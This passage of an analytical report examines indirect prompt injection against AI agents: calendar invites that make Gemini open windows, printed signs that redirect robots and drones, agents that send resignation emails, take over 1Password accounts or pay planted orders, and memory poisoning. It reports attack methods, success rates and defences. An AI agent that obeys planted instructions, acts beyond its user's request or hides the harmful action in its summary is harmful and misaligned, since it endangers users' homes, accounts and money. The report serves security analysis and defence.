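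The 73% figure is a percentage of a list the researchers drew up. Opening the windows, turning on the boiler and switching the lights are three entries on that list, but they use the same technique with a different device named in the invitation's title. Listing more or fewer devices would change the percentage even if Gemini stayed the same. The figure doesn't mean that 73% of attacks succeed or that 73% of users are in danger.

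The paper also sets its own rating scales, and some of the definitions use the outcomes being rated as examples. The examples of a moderate safety impact include a boiler that starts and lights that go out, and the definition of a severe one mentions an open window. Nearly every scenario has the same likelihood, so impact alone decides the order, and any scenario with at least one moderate score falls in the "High-Critical" range. If the safety effect of the boiler and the lights were rated minor, which seems just as reasonable for a light switch, the share of scenarios in that range would fall to 8 of 14, or 57%. The ratings aren't always consistent either. The safety impact of disinformation is minor in the text, which would make it a medium risk, but the table lists the impact as negligible and the risk as low.

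The attack on the windows is rated critical because of its critical privacy score, which decides the rating on its own. In the flat, the shutter went up, which is enough for someone to photograph the residents. The severe safety score is harder to justify, because a burglar would still face a closed pane of glass.

The risk rating is less sensitive to the likelihood score. The average of 2.5 is just above the limit of 2.4, so lowering any one factor by a point gives 2.33, or "likely", but all ten scenarios stay within the "High-Critical" range on the paper's grid. The six factors leave out the chance that Gemini obeys, and also whether the victim owns a connected boiler and has linked it to Gemini. The paper provides a video of each demonstrated attack but no success rate over repeated trials.

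Omissions like these may explain why Google and the researchers rated similar flaws so differently. Google rated Rehberger's memory attack as unlikely, while Nassi and colleagues rated it "very likely". Google was probably estimating how often criminals would try the attack and succeed, whereas the six factors measure how easily they could try it. Wen told WIRED that real prompt injections were "exceedingly rare", which can be true even if an attack takes less than a day to prepare.

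### Google's fixes and the revised risk

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025 through its bug bounty programme. Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes and met the researchers online on 6 March. On 26 June it asked them to include its reply in the paper. The researchers presented the attacks in August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas.

Google's reply lists three main changes:

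- Gemini now asks for the user's explicit approval before potentially risky operations that involve Workspace data, several applications or the control of devices.
- It is better at recognizing and removing suspicious links.
- Classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories, look for malicious instructions in content and filter them out.

Google says it tested these defences by rerunning the original attacks with many variations, but it published no figures. In its reply, Google also calls the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them on working accounts.

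Of the possible changes, asking the user for approval most directly addresses the boiler attack. A confirmation before any device action doesn't depend on detecting the attack, whereas a classifier may miss a title with new wording. Google had already listed confirmations among its five layers of protection in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy*, published on 13 June 2025. Nassi and colleagues note that these layers either didn't work or weren't yet in place during their tests. It is unclear from their account whether the attacks got past a confirmation step or whether there wasn't one yet.

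The researchers also estimated how far the risk would fall if developers combined five measures:

- **Context isolation:** agents share only their output with the orchestrator.
- **Chaining prevention:** only the orchestrator may start an agent, and the user must confirm any additional tool that the same agent uses in one step.
- **Input and output checks:** simple rules look for offensive words and for the @ sign, which Gemini's users type to call an agent.
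- **Control-flow integrity:** after a tool has brought in outside data, the assistant may not start other agents unless the user confirms.
- **A/B testing:** the system compares the outcome with and without the outside data and asks the user if the two differ.

Control-flow integrity and A/B testing are the main defenses against delayed triggers. A/B testing exposes the attack by comparing how the assistant responds to "thanks" with and without the planted title, since it calls the Home Agent instead of replying politely only when the title is present. This method works better for calendars than for bills. Marta's assistant has to read an invoice to pay it, so its actions would differ with and without the invoice even when the supplier is honest.

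The other measures look weaker. The attacks succeeded even though Gemini already had context isolation and let only the orchestrator start agents. The planted titles that the paper prints for opening Zoom and the browser contain no @ sign, so the check for @ signs would have missed them.

The paper assumes that, with all five measures in place, an attacker would need a cluster of specialized processors (equipment score 1), doctoral-level expertise (1), detailed knowledge of the defences (0) and several months of preparation (0). The window of opportunity stays at 3 and user interaction at 2. The six scores average 1.17, which is rated "unlikely". On the same grid, the six worst scenarios drop to medium and the rest to low or very low.

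That result has very little margin, because "unlikely" ends at 1.2 and one more point on any factor would give 1.33, or "moderately likely". The six medium scenarios, including the windows, would then be rated high again. The new factor scores are judgements that weren't tested by attacking a protected system. The paper's five measures also differ from the ones Google adopted, so the revised ratings describe a hypothetical assistant rather than the one people use.

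In a later post about its defences, Google writes that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on". Jungco (2026) reports in *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* that Yair, one of the three researchers, and his company SafeBreach later obtained similar device actions through phone notifications. According to The Hacker News (2026), Google confirmed in November 2025 that it had mitigated these attacks.

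## Signs and scenes that redirect robots, drones and vehicles

Switching on the boiler in Tel Aviv required a Google account, an invitation and an assistant with access to the heating. Words on a sheet of paper may be enough to change what a robot does next if it plans its movements from camera images. Several research teams have shown this since 2025, mostly in simulators and on photographs. None attacked a commercial robot or vehicle in use.

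### How a written word becomes a movement

These robots, drones and vehicles use a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text together as input and outputs text. The software sends the model a camera image and a task, such as choosing a rooftop to land on. The model outputs a short decision or a list of steps, which ordinary control software turns into movement. Any sign in the camera's view appears in the image, and the model can wrongly treat it as part of the request, as it can with text in an email.

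An assistant that operates a device through its software interface picks from a list of functions that each do one known thing. Turning on a boiler has much the same effect every time, so a designer can decide in advance that it needs confirmation. But a command to drive forward is harmless in an empty corridor and dangerous when somebody is standing there, so the designer can't judge it without knowing the scene.

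Strangers' instructions are also harder to block here, because a camera takes in every poster in front of it, whereas a calendar can reject invitations from unknown senders. Designers can't simply make robots ignore writing, either. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) mention videos of autonomous vehicles struggling with road workers who direct traffic by holding up signs, and a car that ignored all text would do worse.

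Planted text can mislead a robot without giving it an order. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) examines printed stickers that make a household robot mistake one object for another. It cites a test of 99 vision-language models whose accuracy fell by 26% on average when misleading text appeared in the picture. This is information injection, meaning false content that a machine accepts as evidence. Because it contains no instruction, a filter that looks for commands would miss it.

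### Talking a robot past its rules

In other research, the attacker is the person giving the robot its orders. The best-known example is RoboPAIR, which automatically writes prompts to make a robot's language model break its developer's rules. Dorzhiev (2026) notes in *RIPA* that it succeeded 100% of the time, though with samples of only five. BadRobot did something similar by voice.

This is called jailbreaking, and the person trying to cause harm is the user, not a third party. A robot that refused every harmful order might still put fruit in the wrong basket because of a note on the table, so the success rate of one kind of attack is little guide to that of the other. The evidence also differs. Among the attacks listed in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a jailbreak called Blindfold has results from a real robot, while PINA, a prompt injection attack on navigation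 agents, has results only from simulation.

### CHAI: designing a sign that works

CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI". Embodied AI is AI that controls a physical machine. The attacker can put a sign in the machine's view but cannot touch the machine or break into its software. The attacker knows the task and the operator's standing instructions to the model, and can practise on the same model beforehand.

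A simple sign often fails to redirect a vehicle. When Burbano's team showed OpenAI's GPT-4o signs telling a car to go on while pedestrians were crossing, the model correctly gave the command to stop. When the team showed it one of the same signs in different colours, it gave the command to proceed.

The researchers therefore automated the search for a good sign. A second language model proposes short phrases, tests them on sample pictures and uses the results to suggest better ones, until it has a list of about ten. An optimizer then searches for the combination of phrase and colours that makes the target model give the attacker's answer on the largest share of pictures. It samples combinations at random, keeps the most successful and focuses the next round of sampling around them.

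The attacker doesn't know exactly where the camera will be, so the same sign has to work on many pictures. In tests against GPT-4o, signs tailored to single views of a landing site succeeded 84% of the time on those views but 48% on new ones. The general sign succeeded 73% and 71% of the time, respectively.

They tested three tasks:

- **Landing:** a drone has to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof. The pictures come from a simulator.
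- **Driving:** a research system called DriveLM decides what a car should do. The researchers added signs digitally to real street photographs.
- **Tracking:** a system called CloudTrack helps a drone find a particular police car, and the attacker puts the police department's name on a different car. These pictures are also simulated.

The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer on pictures that the researchers had not used to design the sign. InternVL is a smaller model with open weights.

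| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Tracking | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

InternVL gave the attacker's answer on a third of the driving pictures even without a sign, and adding the sign raised that share by only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without a sign but was much easier to hijack with one. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better reading of text, which suggests that improving a model's vision can make it more vulnerable. They give a success rate of 95.5% for tracking in their introduction, but the highest figure in their results is 92.5%.

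These figures are all based on answers to still pictures. In one further test, a simulated drone flew to one of two roofs. It always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it went to the debris-strewn roof in 92% of runs when a sign declared that roof safe.

The team also used a small robotic car in a laboratory. They parked a second vehicle in front of it, so the right command was to stop, and printed a sign telling the car to proceed. GPT-4o's command was to go in 88% of cases with the sign on the parked vehicle and 92.5% with the sign beside it, compared with 4% without a sign. InternVL's figures were 54% and 42%, compared with 17%. One of GPT-4o's explanations mentioned a possible collision but cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to move.

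Burbano and colleagues define a success as a command that makes the car drive forward and collide. But they scored the commands the model gave in response to photographs from the car's camera, and they report no collisions. The experiment shows that a printed sign still works in poor lighting and through a real lens, but it is weaker evidence that the car would have crashed.

### Studies from 2026

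In CHAI, the attacker knows what the machine has been asked to do. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*. They chose wording that models read easily and placed it where a model was likely to pay attention. Across ten models, the attacks succeeded 70 to 98% of the time in simulation, and more than 80% of the time with a real ground vehicle carrying a camera. The researchers define the attacker's goal as getting a particular output from the model, so a success doesn't imply that the vehicle moved.

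*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) reports that a note's wording greatly affected whether it worked. The researchers photographed a robot arm's workspace with three coloured baskets and some plastic fruit and vegetables. The operator wanted a fruit in the blue basket. The researchers placed one of 20 printed notes below the baskets and asked three models for a plan, in 5,670 trials. The notes worked in 27.0% of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. The arm never moved, because the researchers wanted to study the model's decision separately from the motors.

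Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes claiming to come from an operator, a control system or a safety procedure worked in 57 to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the operator had phrased the task.

More detailed instructions from the operator sometimes made the planted notes more effective. Notes that rewrote the sorting rule always failed when the operator simply asked for a fruit in the blue basket, but when the operator spelled out the rule for every basket, they succeeded in 38% of trials on Gemini and 20% on GPT-4o. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating a rule gives the note something to overwrite.

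The model's explanation mentioned the note in 99.9% of the successful attacks, which the researchers call "conscious" compliance. That term may overstate the finding, because the required format put the explanation after the choice of basket, so the model could have been justifying a choice it had already made. Even so, a defender could have detected nearly every successful attack by logging and checking the explanations.

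The researchers also tried three defences:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Asking the model again to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Painting over all text in the picture | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Painting over the text works only for robots that never need to read, so it would be a poor choice for one that fetches medicines by their labels. The tests also used the same 20 notes throughout, and nobody rewrote them to beat the defences, as a determined attacker would.

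In one of two studies that used moving simulated robots, Dorzhiev had a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, read a label on an object and drive to the zone it named. He added text redirecting it to another zone and ran each version 100 times on five models. With Llama 3.3 70B, the robot went to the wrong zone every time. Two smaller models resisted a blunt override but always followed text that imitated a system message or a model's formatting markers. These rates probably overstate the danger to other robots, because this one took its legitimate orders from the same label, so the model had no separate user request to compare with the planted one.

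Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, tested household robots in a simulated kitchen, using GPT-4o-mini. They inserted the hostile text directly into the list of things a robot had observed instead of having the robot read it from a sign, so they describe their rates as an upper bound. Their success rate is the share of hostile steps the robot completed, not the share of trials. In the three most direct comparisons of wording, robots completed an average of 63% of the steps when told to break a mug and an egg, but only 15% when told to put a knife in a microwave, which took four steps in the right order.

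In 10 of 80 runs with a single robot, the robot finished both its own task and the hostile one, so an owner who checked only whether the groceries were in the fridge would not have noticed the attack. In tests with two robots, one model call planned for both. When the researchers planted text in the first robot's observations, the second robot carried out hostile actions in all five runs. Text planted in the second robot's observations never made the first robot do so. Nagaraja and colleagues explain that the model had already chosen the first robot's action by the time it reached the second robot's observations.

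### Between the decision and the motors

In a well-designed machine, several conventional safeguards come after the model:

- **A motion controller** turns a decision such as "go to the left shelf" into motor commands, many times a second, within the machine's physical limits.
- **Collision avoidance** uses range sensors to brake or steer away when something is too close, whatever the planner has asked for.
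- **Speed and force limits** cap how fast the machine moves and how hard it pushes.
- **An emergency stop** lets a person halt the machine, usually by cutting power to its motors.

These checks work independently of the model and don't read signs, so no wording on a sign can influence them. Ling and colleagues note that vision-language models are still too slow for the safety-critical control loops of cars, which leaves braking to faster conventional systems.

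The experiments mostly left these safeguards out:

| Experiment | Setting | What the machine did | Safeguards on motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI, landing | Simulated drone | Went to the unsafe roof | None described |
| CHAI, driving | Laboratory car, scored on photographs | No collisions reported | None described |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | Photographs of a real workspace | Nothing | Motion left out of the study |
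| Dorzhiev | Simulated wheeled robot | Drove towards the wrong zone | None in the described chain from label to wheels |
| Nagaraja and colleagues | Simulated household robots | Broke objects | Assumed no runtime safety filters |

Dorzhiev tested a text filter, which checks words rather than movement. It stopped the known attacks, but disguised versions got through in 10.2% of trials. Nagaraja's kitchen simulator rejected a hostile action in only one run, and that was because the robot hadn't met a physical precondition for it.

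The safeguards would change some of these results much more than others. The laboratory car is the easiest case, because a range sensor would detect the parked vehicle and the car would brake regardless of the sign. The drone is harder, because it has to approach a surface to land, and its collision avoidance must allow that. The safeguards would do very little for the rest. Following the wrong car is physically no more dangerous than following the right one, and a robot can put a knife in a microwave slowly without hitting anything. Collision avoidance, like the €500 limit on Marta's payments, prevents only the kind of harm its designers had in mind.

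Safeguards can also fail if they rely on the same information as the model. Dorzhiev fed the simulated robot false distance readings through its internal network, and the model turned or stopped as he intended in every run. He acknowledges that an attacker with this access could send commands directly to the wheels. But false readings are harder to detect, because the logs would show a robot reacting sensibly to obstacles. A collision-avoidance system using the same readings would also fail, so it needs a sensor feed that the attacker can't reach.

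Some attackers may only want the machine to stop. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) covers text in a scene that makes a robot's model reason for too long. A cautious controller would halt a warehouse robot until the model answered, which would keep people safe but still give the attacker the delay. A drone can't wait indefinitely, because it has to land before its battery runs out.

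## Messages sent and account settings changed

Few agents control a robot, but many can send an email or edit an account. These actions can still do a lot of damage, because other people act on a message and a changed setting stays in force after the agent has finished.

### Why small changes matter

When an agent sends a message, the recipient sees the user's name on it. If Marta's assistant emailed her customers a new account number for their payments, they would have good reason to believe it, because the email would come from her real address. Her €500 limit wouldn't apply to those payments, since the money would leave the customers' accounts.

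Changing a setting can give a thief control of an account. Many services send password-reset links to the email address on file, so if he changes that address, he can often reset the password. A mail-forwarding rule would send him a copy of every new message until somebody deleted the rule.

Payment limits don't catch changes to settings such as a saved account number. Suppose planted text makes Marta's assistant replace her timber supplier's account number in her address book. The edit moves no money, so the assistant doesn't ask her to approve it. A week later she approves a genuine €3,000 invoice from the supplier, and the money goes to the thief. Every later payment to the supplier also goes to the thief until someone notices the change.

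*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar attack in simulated copies of Gmail, PayPal and other services. One planted instruction was to update the user's emergency contact, and another was to transfer a deposit to that contact. Each looked like an ordinary chore, but carrying out both sent the deposit to the attacker.

In Chen and colleagues' wider tests, agents were more vulnerable in communication tools such as Gmail, WhatsApp and Calendar than in PayPal or online shops. The researchers think agents are more careful with money because it is obviously sensitive. If so, an attacker may do better by changing a contact first and leaving the payment for later.

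They also found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits often carried out a harmful tool call and refused only afterwards, which is too late if the call sent an email. They suspect that these kits run several calls as a batch, which leaves the model little chance to consider each one.

### The resignation email

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which the agent in its Atlas browser resigned from a job on its user's behalf. It went as follows:

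1. The attacker sends the user an email containing an instruction to write to the user's chief executive and resign.
2. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply.
3. The agent comes across the email while doing this and treats the instruction as authoritative.
4. It sends the resignation letter and never writes the out-of-office reply.

OpenAI found the attack with another language model it had trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to hijack the browser agent. The attacking model drafts planted text and tries it on a simulation of the agent. It gets back a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, revises the text and tries again. OpenAI says this produced attacks that ran over tens or even hundreds of steps, including strategies that its human testers and outside reports had missed. Outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, so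 OpenAI hopes to find such attacks first.

OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent's model to resist these attacks, released it to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it. According to Tech Digest's *OpenAI warns prompt injection attacks remain persistent risk for AI browsers*, the updated system detected and blocked the resignation attack. This is weak evidence that the defences work, because OpenAI had used the same attack to improve them. A spokesperson declined to say whether successful injections had measurably fallen.

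OpenAI repeats its launch advice about logged-out mode and adds that users should check confirmation requests and give specific instructions. The user in the demonstration had already given a specific instruction. OpenAI designs its agents to ask for confirmation before sending an email, but it doesn't explain how the letter was sent despite that step.

### A password changed through a calendar invitation

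In March 2026, Zenity (2026), which sells security for AI agents, disclosed a family of vulnerabilities in AI browsers that it called PleaseFix. The name is a play on ClickFix, a trick that gets people to carry out malicious actions themselves. One attack stole files from the user's computer. Another used Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to take over the user's account with the password manager 1Password.

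Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack that began when a user asked Comet to handle a meeting invitation. Below the meeting details, the researchers had placed instructions that imitated Comet's internal format. Comet followed them in its side panel while the user still saw the calendar. It opened the 1Password website and changed the account password to one the attacker had chosen. It also collected the account's email address and Secret Key, a long code that 1Password requires along with the password to sign in on a new device. Comet sent these details to the attacker and returned a harmless-looking answer to the user.

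The attack relied on the user having 1Password's browser extension installed and unlocked, and didn't break 1Password's encryption or login. In the researchers' tests, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and signed the browser in to the 1Password website automatically. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a further proof of identity at login, would have kept the attacker out of the account. The researchers also showed that Comet could read individual passwords in the open vault and send them out, which multi-factor authentication would not have prevented.

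Zenity calls this a zero-click attack because the user does nothing after asking for help with the meeting. Nassi and colleagues would probably call it a "1/2-click" attack because it needs that request.

Zenity reported the problem to both companies on 3 November 2025. 1Password concluded three weeks later that its product was not at fault, but in January 2026 it published an advisory and added new settings. Users can now turn off automatic sign-in and make the extension ask before it fills in a password. The request appears in a pop-up that the browser agent can't see. Perplexity acknowledged the vulnerability in December. In February it improved its detection of planted instructions, made the agent stricter about asking for confirmation, and let users block the agent from chosen websites.

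According to Zenity's announcement, Perplexity fixed the underlying problem before the disclosure, but Zenity's researchers were more cautious. They considered the website block Perplexity's strongest measure because no wording can get the agent past it, although users had to set it up themselves. 1Password's long unlock period and automatic sign-in also remained the default. Users who kept the default settings still depended on confirmation requests and better detection. There is some reason to doubt the new fix, because Zenity twice got around an earlier one that blocked the agent from opening local files.

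### Support agents with power over other people's accounts

Anyone who can contact a company can try to manipulate its support agent, which often has permission to change customers' accounts. Criminals did this to Meta's support agent in 2026, although they didn't use planted text.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains a failure in an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of Instagram. Attackers asked for a password-reset link and gave an email address that didn't belong to the account. The system should have rejected the request, but it sent them the link. According to a filing with the Maine Attorney General, the breach affected 20,225 people, began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May.

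Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a much higher number than Meta's letter. The two counts may cover different groups, since the letter counts only accounts that lacked two-factor authentication and that someone had probably entered. The official filing is the safer source.

Krebs on Security (2026) reported that attackers briefly defaced the Obama White House's Instagram account with pro-Iranian images after instructions for the trick spread on Telegram. They also took accounts with short, sought-after names to resell. According to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, two of these names were reportedly worth over $1 million together. The Decoder says the attackers bypassed two-factor authentication entirely, but Meta says they could log in only to accounts without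 it.

The Decoder calls the attack a prompt injection. Meta says that the tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug kept separate code from comparing the two email addresses. Meta has some reason to prefer that explanation, since it has continued to expand its use of AI. If Meta is right, even a model with perfect resistance to injection would have sent the same links. Ordinary software that checked the address would have stopped the attack under either explanation. The Decoder suggests sending a confirmation to the original address.

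The cases that did involve planted or forged text are demonstrations. In tests described in Ayoub and De Ceukelaire's *Hacking AI customer service agents* (2026), support agents sent phishing mail from a company's own address, approved a $4,200 refund because of a forged approval, and stored an instruction until a later email arrived. In TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, one planted support ticket made an agent steal credentials through an old flaw in a database tool that was supposed to be read-only.

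For *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede spent a month attacking two assistants that worked inside a company's chat system. The assistants acted with the broad rights of their own service accounts, not the rights of the employee making the request, so an employee could use them to do things he had no permission to do himself. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often third-party attacks succeeded in simulated customer-service work. They succeeded 23.4% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 75.1% of the time against an agent built with Google's kit on Gemini 3 Pro. These figures include attacks that tampered with the agent's tools, which an ordinary customer couldn't do. Across all types of work, attacks that only planted text in content the agent read succeeded 19.7% and 26.7% of the time, respectively,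 so the two agents were much closer on the kind of attack a stranger could attempt.

### One reading, many actions

Most of the attacks so far need the agent to read the planted text each time. Saved memory removes that limit because the agent carries its notes into later conversations. If planted text gets into a note, deleting the original email doesn't remove it. The note then appears alongside facts the user supplied, with nothing to show that a stranger wrote it.

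*Pwn the Enterprise* describes a demonstration on ChatGPT similar to Rehberger's memory attack on Gemini, in which a planted memory made the chatbot persuade its user to do something foolish. Both attacks changed what the assistant told people. An assistant with tools could also act on a false memory, for example by using a stored "new address" whenever it sends an invoice.

Planted text can make an agent repeat an action by fooling it once into creating a scheduled task. At each scheduled time, the application starts the agent and gives it the stored instruction as if the user had requested it. If Marta's assistant could schedule payments, a weekly transfer of €480 would cost her €24,960 in a year, and every payment would be under her limit.

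An attacker might also create a new agent. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, reported a warning that a single phishing link could have made ChatGPT's workplace agent builder create a malicious agent. Such an agent might keep working after the user closed the conversation that produced it.

### Noticing and undoing the damage

Attackers can also instruct an agent to hide what it has done. The public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) tested whether attacks could do this. In one scenario, a shopping assistant had to write a product review, and an existing review contained the planted text. An attack counted as successful only if the assistant made the harmful tool call and its reply gave the user no hint of it. A user who relies on the agent's summary may therefore miss the attack.

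The sent folder, the list of saved memories and the account's security page are better places to look. Many services also send an alert when someone changes a password, but an agent with access to the mailbox could delete the alert, as in Willison's example of the stolen reset messages. An alert sent to a phone the agent can't control is safer.

Meta took more than six weeks to discover the Instagram breach. It then switched off the tool and cancelled every reset link the faulty code had produced, so that the attackers couldn't keep using them. It also made the owners of affected accounts pass a security check and reset their passwords. In a notice to users in California, Meta said it had contacted people whose linked Facebook or Threads accounts were affected. The Decoder cites reports that some owners had earlier been unable to reach a human, and that a manual review took days, by which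 time thieves had resold some accounts.

| Case | Status | Permission used | What the victim did | What can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation email | Demonstration | Sending email | Asked for an out-of-office reply | The user can retract it, but the chief executive has read it |
| 1Password takeover | Demonstration | An open login session | Asked for help with an invitation | The owner may regain the account, but must change every password in it |
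| Changed emergency contact | Simulation | Editing contacts and paying | Gave the agent an ordinary task | The contact, but perhaps not the payment |
| Refund after a forged approval | Demonstration | Issuing refunds | Nothing | The company can try to recover the money |
| Instagram takeovers | Real incident, no planted text | Resetting passwords | Nothing | Meta can restore access, but not the privacy of messages already read |
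| False memory in Gemini | Demonstration | Saving notes | Uploaded a document and typed a short reply | The user can delete the note after finding it |

A deleted calendar event is easier to undo than anything else in the table except the false memory, because no outsider has seen or received anything.

The table also shows that asking the user for approval does not always protect the account owner. The owner of the 1Password account could have refused the password change if Comet had asked. A request for confirmation in the Instagram support chat would not have helped the owners, because the thief was the one talking to the agent.

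## Planted payment orders and agents that hold wallets

A thief who hijacks an agent with a payment tool can have it pay him directly, without first changing a password or an address book. People have planted payment orders on live websites, and in May 2026 an attacker used a public post to steal from the wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. That theft is the best-documented loss to a planted order so far. Most of the other evidence comes from orders with no known victim and from tests in which researchers attacked their own wallets.

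### Payment orders on live websites

In April 2026 the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a catalogue of planted instructions the company had found on live websites. Two of them are meant to obtain money. One is in a code comment, which browsers don't display, and gives a PayPal link, a fixed amount of $5,000 and the steps an agent should take to complete the payment. The other is in a page's metadata, the machine-readable description that search engines use, and is meant to steer donations to a Stripe payment link. The other eight have aims such as stealing access keys, deleting files, sending visitors to a particular site or stopping an assistant from answering.

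Forcepoint found the PayPal order, though some press accounts credit Google. The two companies' findings are easy to confuse because they were published in the same week, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers both. Google's study describes no payment order, while Sewani shows the code and names the website.

The exact amount, link and steps show what the page's author wanted an agent to do. Sewani argues that they also show a finished weapon rather than a probe, but he doesn't report that any agent read the page or made a payment. His statement that in every case "a real-world action executes" describes what the attackers planned.

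The instructions also vary in purpose. One tells the assistant to write a poem about corn, and another tells it to repeat the word "cows" in a summary. A third asks for a secret key but also tells the assistant not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, so whoever wrote it may just have wanted to stop contestants from using AI. Sewani takes the similar wording on several sites as a sign of organized tooling, but he notes that security blogs and manuals quote the same phrases, so the wording could have been copied from there.

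### A fake licence for $3

A more careful attempt appears in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The security company found a website that imitates the documentation of a Python software package. The scam works as follows:

1. The attacker fills the page with keywords so that it ranks high when someone searches for the package or for help installing it.
2. An agent working on a developer's coding problem opens the page.
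3. Text positioned outside the visible screen, together with structured data meant for search engines, tells the agent that an error comes from a missing licence key, which costs $3.
4. The agent pays by card, or sends about 0.0012 ETH (ether, the currency of the Ethereum network) to the attacker's wallet.
5. The page produces a fake key, so the purchase seems to have worked.

Human visitors see the same payment options, so the page is also an ordinary scam. Zscaler found ten code repositories under one GitHub account that link to similar sites.

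The order is hard to spot because the hidden text gives the agent a false reason why its task requires a payment. A model that has learned to refuse requests unrelated to the user's goal would have little reason to refuse this one.

Zscaler tested the page on an agent with tools for browsing and paying, in a sandbox with no real money. It ran the agent on 26 models, and four paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler doesn't say how many times it ran each model, so the test shows that these four can fall for the page but not how often they would. It removed the agent's spending limit to measure the greatest possible exposure, but that probably made little difference, because few limits would stop a $3 payment.

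There is no sign that an agent outside the sandbox paid. The attacker's wallet had received money, but only in amounts larger than the one specified on the page, and Zscaler thinks the attacker may have used the wallet in earlier scams.

Zscaler tested a second site, which impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the site claimed that it was DeBank's authoritative address. The test measured only whether models believed this claim, and two of the 26 did. GPT-5.4 believed it when the site appeared among other pages that didn't include the real one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 believed it when it saw only the fake site. No model believed it when Zscaler also supplied the real site. An agent choosing a payee is similarly safer if it can compare a new address with one it already knows to be right.

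Stronger models can fall for false documentation too. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku each operated a wallet on a local research blockchain through ten tasks, six of which contained planted text. Both models ignored an invoice with a false address and an advertisement for a fake trading pool. When a price tool's output included a request for an extra fee, Opus completed the trade without paying it, and Haiku declined the whole task.

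However, both models proposed a deposit to a fake bridge (a bridge moves tokens between blockchains) because the documentation recommended it. Haiku, by its own account, also tried to follow two other planted orders, but a safety filter in the surrounding software blocked them. Opus therefore tried to follow one of the six planted orders, and Haiku three. Each model attempted each task only once, and the agents knew that the blockchain was a testbed, which may have made them more careful. Still, the only order that worked on both models was in the documentation, as Zscaler's fake licence was, and agents normally read documentation to find out what to do.

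### Why attackers ask for small sums

Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, told SC Media that the company suspects the attacker chose sums of $1 to $5 deliberately. They are too small to trigger fraud alerts or make the user suspicious, and they stay within the spending limits that agents typically have.

By simple arithmetic, large orders seem more profitable. An order for $5,000 earns as much as an order for $3 even if only about one in 1,667 of the agents that would pay $3 would also pay $5,000.

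Many agents could not pay $5,000, however persuasive the page, because they have a spending limit of, say, $50 or a card that would be declined. A $3 order can succeed against nearly any agent that can pay at all. The low price also makes the story more believable, since developers do buy cheap licences for their tools.

Small sums may also let a scam run for longer. A user who finds $5,000 missing will complain the same day, and the payment company can freeze the recipient's account. The same user may not question a $3 charge for a software licence, especially as the agent received a licence key in return.

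Spending limits apply to each owner separately, so an attacker can still collect small payments from many owners. If 10,000 agents each paid $3, the attacker would have $30,000, and no owner would have come near a limit. Marta's €500 threshold would not stop this, nor would one of €5.

### How Grok came to have a wallet

The theft of May 2026 involved two automated accounts on the social network X. Grok replies to people who mention it, and Bankrbot manages cryptocurrency for users of a service called Bankr. Users tag Bankrbot in a post to give it instructions, such as sending tokens to a friend. According to ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok*, Bankr links a person's X login to a wallet that it generates when they first interact with the bot.

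Grok got its wallet in the same way. On 7 March 2025 an X user asked it to name a new token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankr created the token. Grok's account counted as the creator, so its wallet began to collect trading fees.

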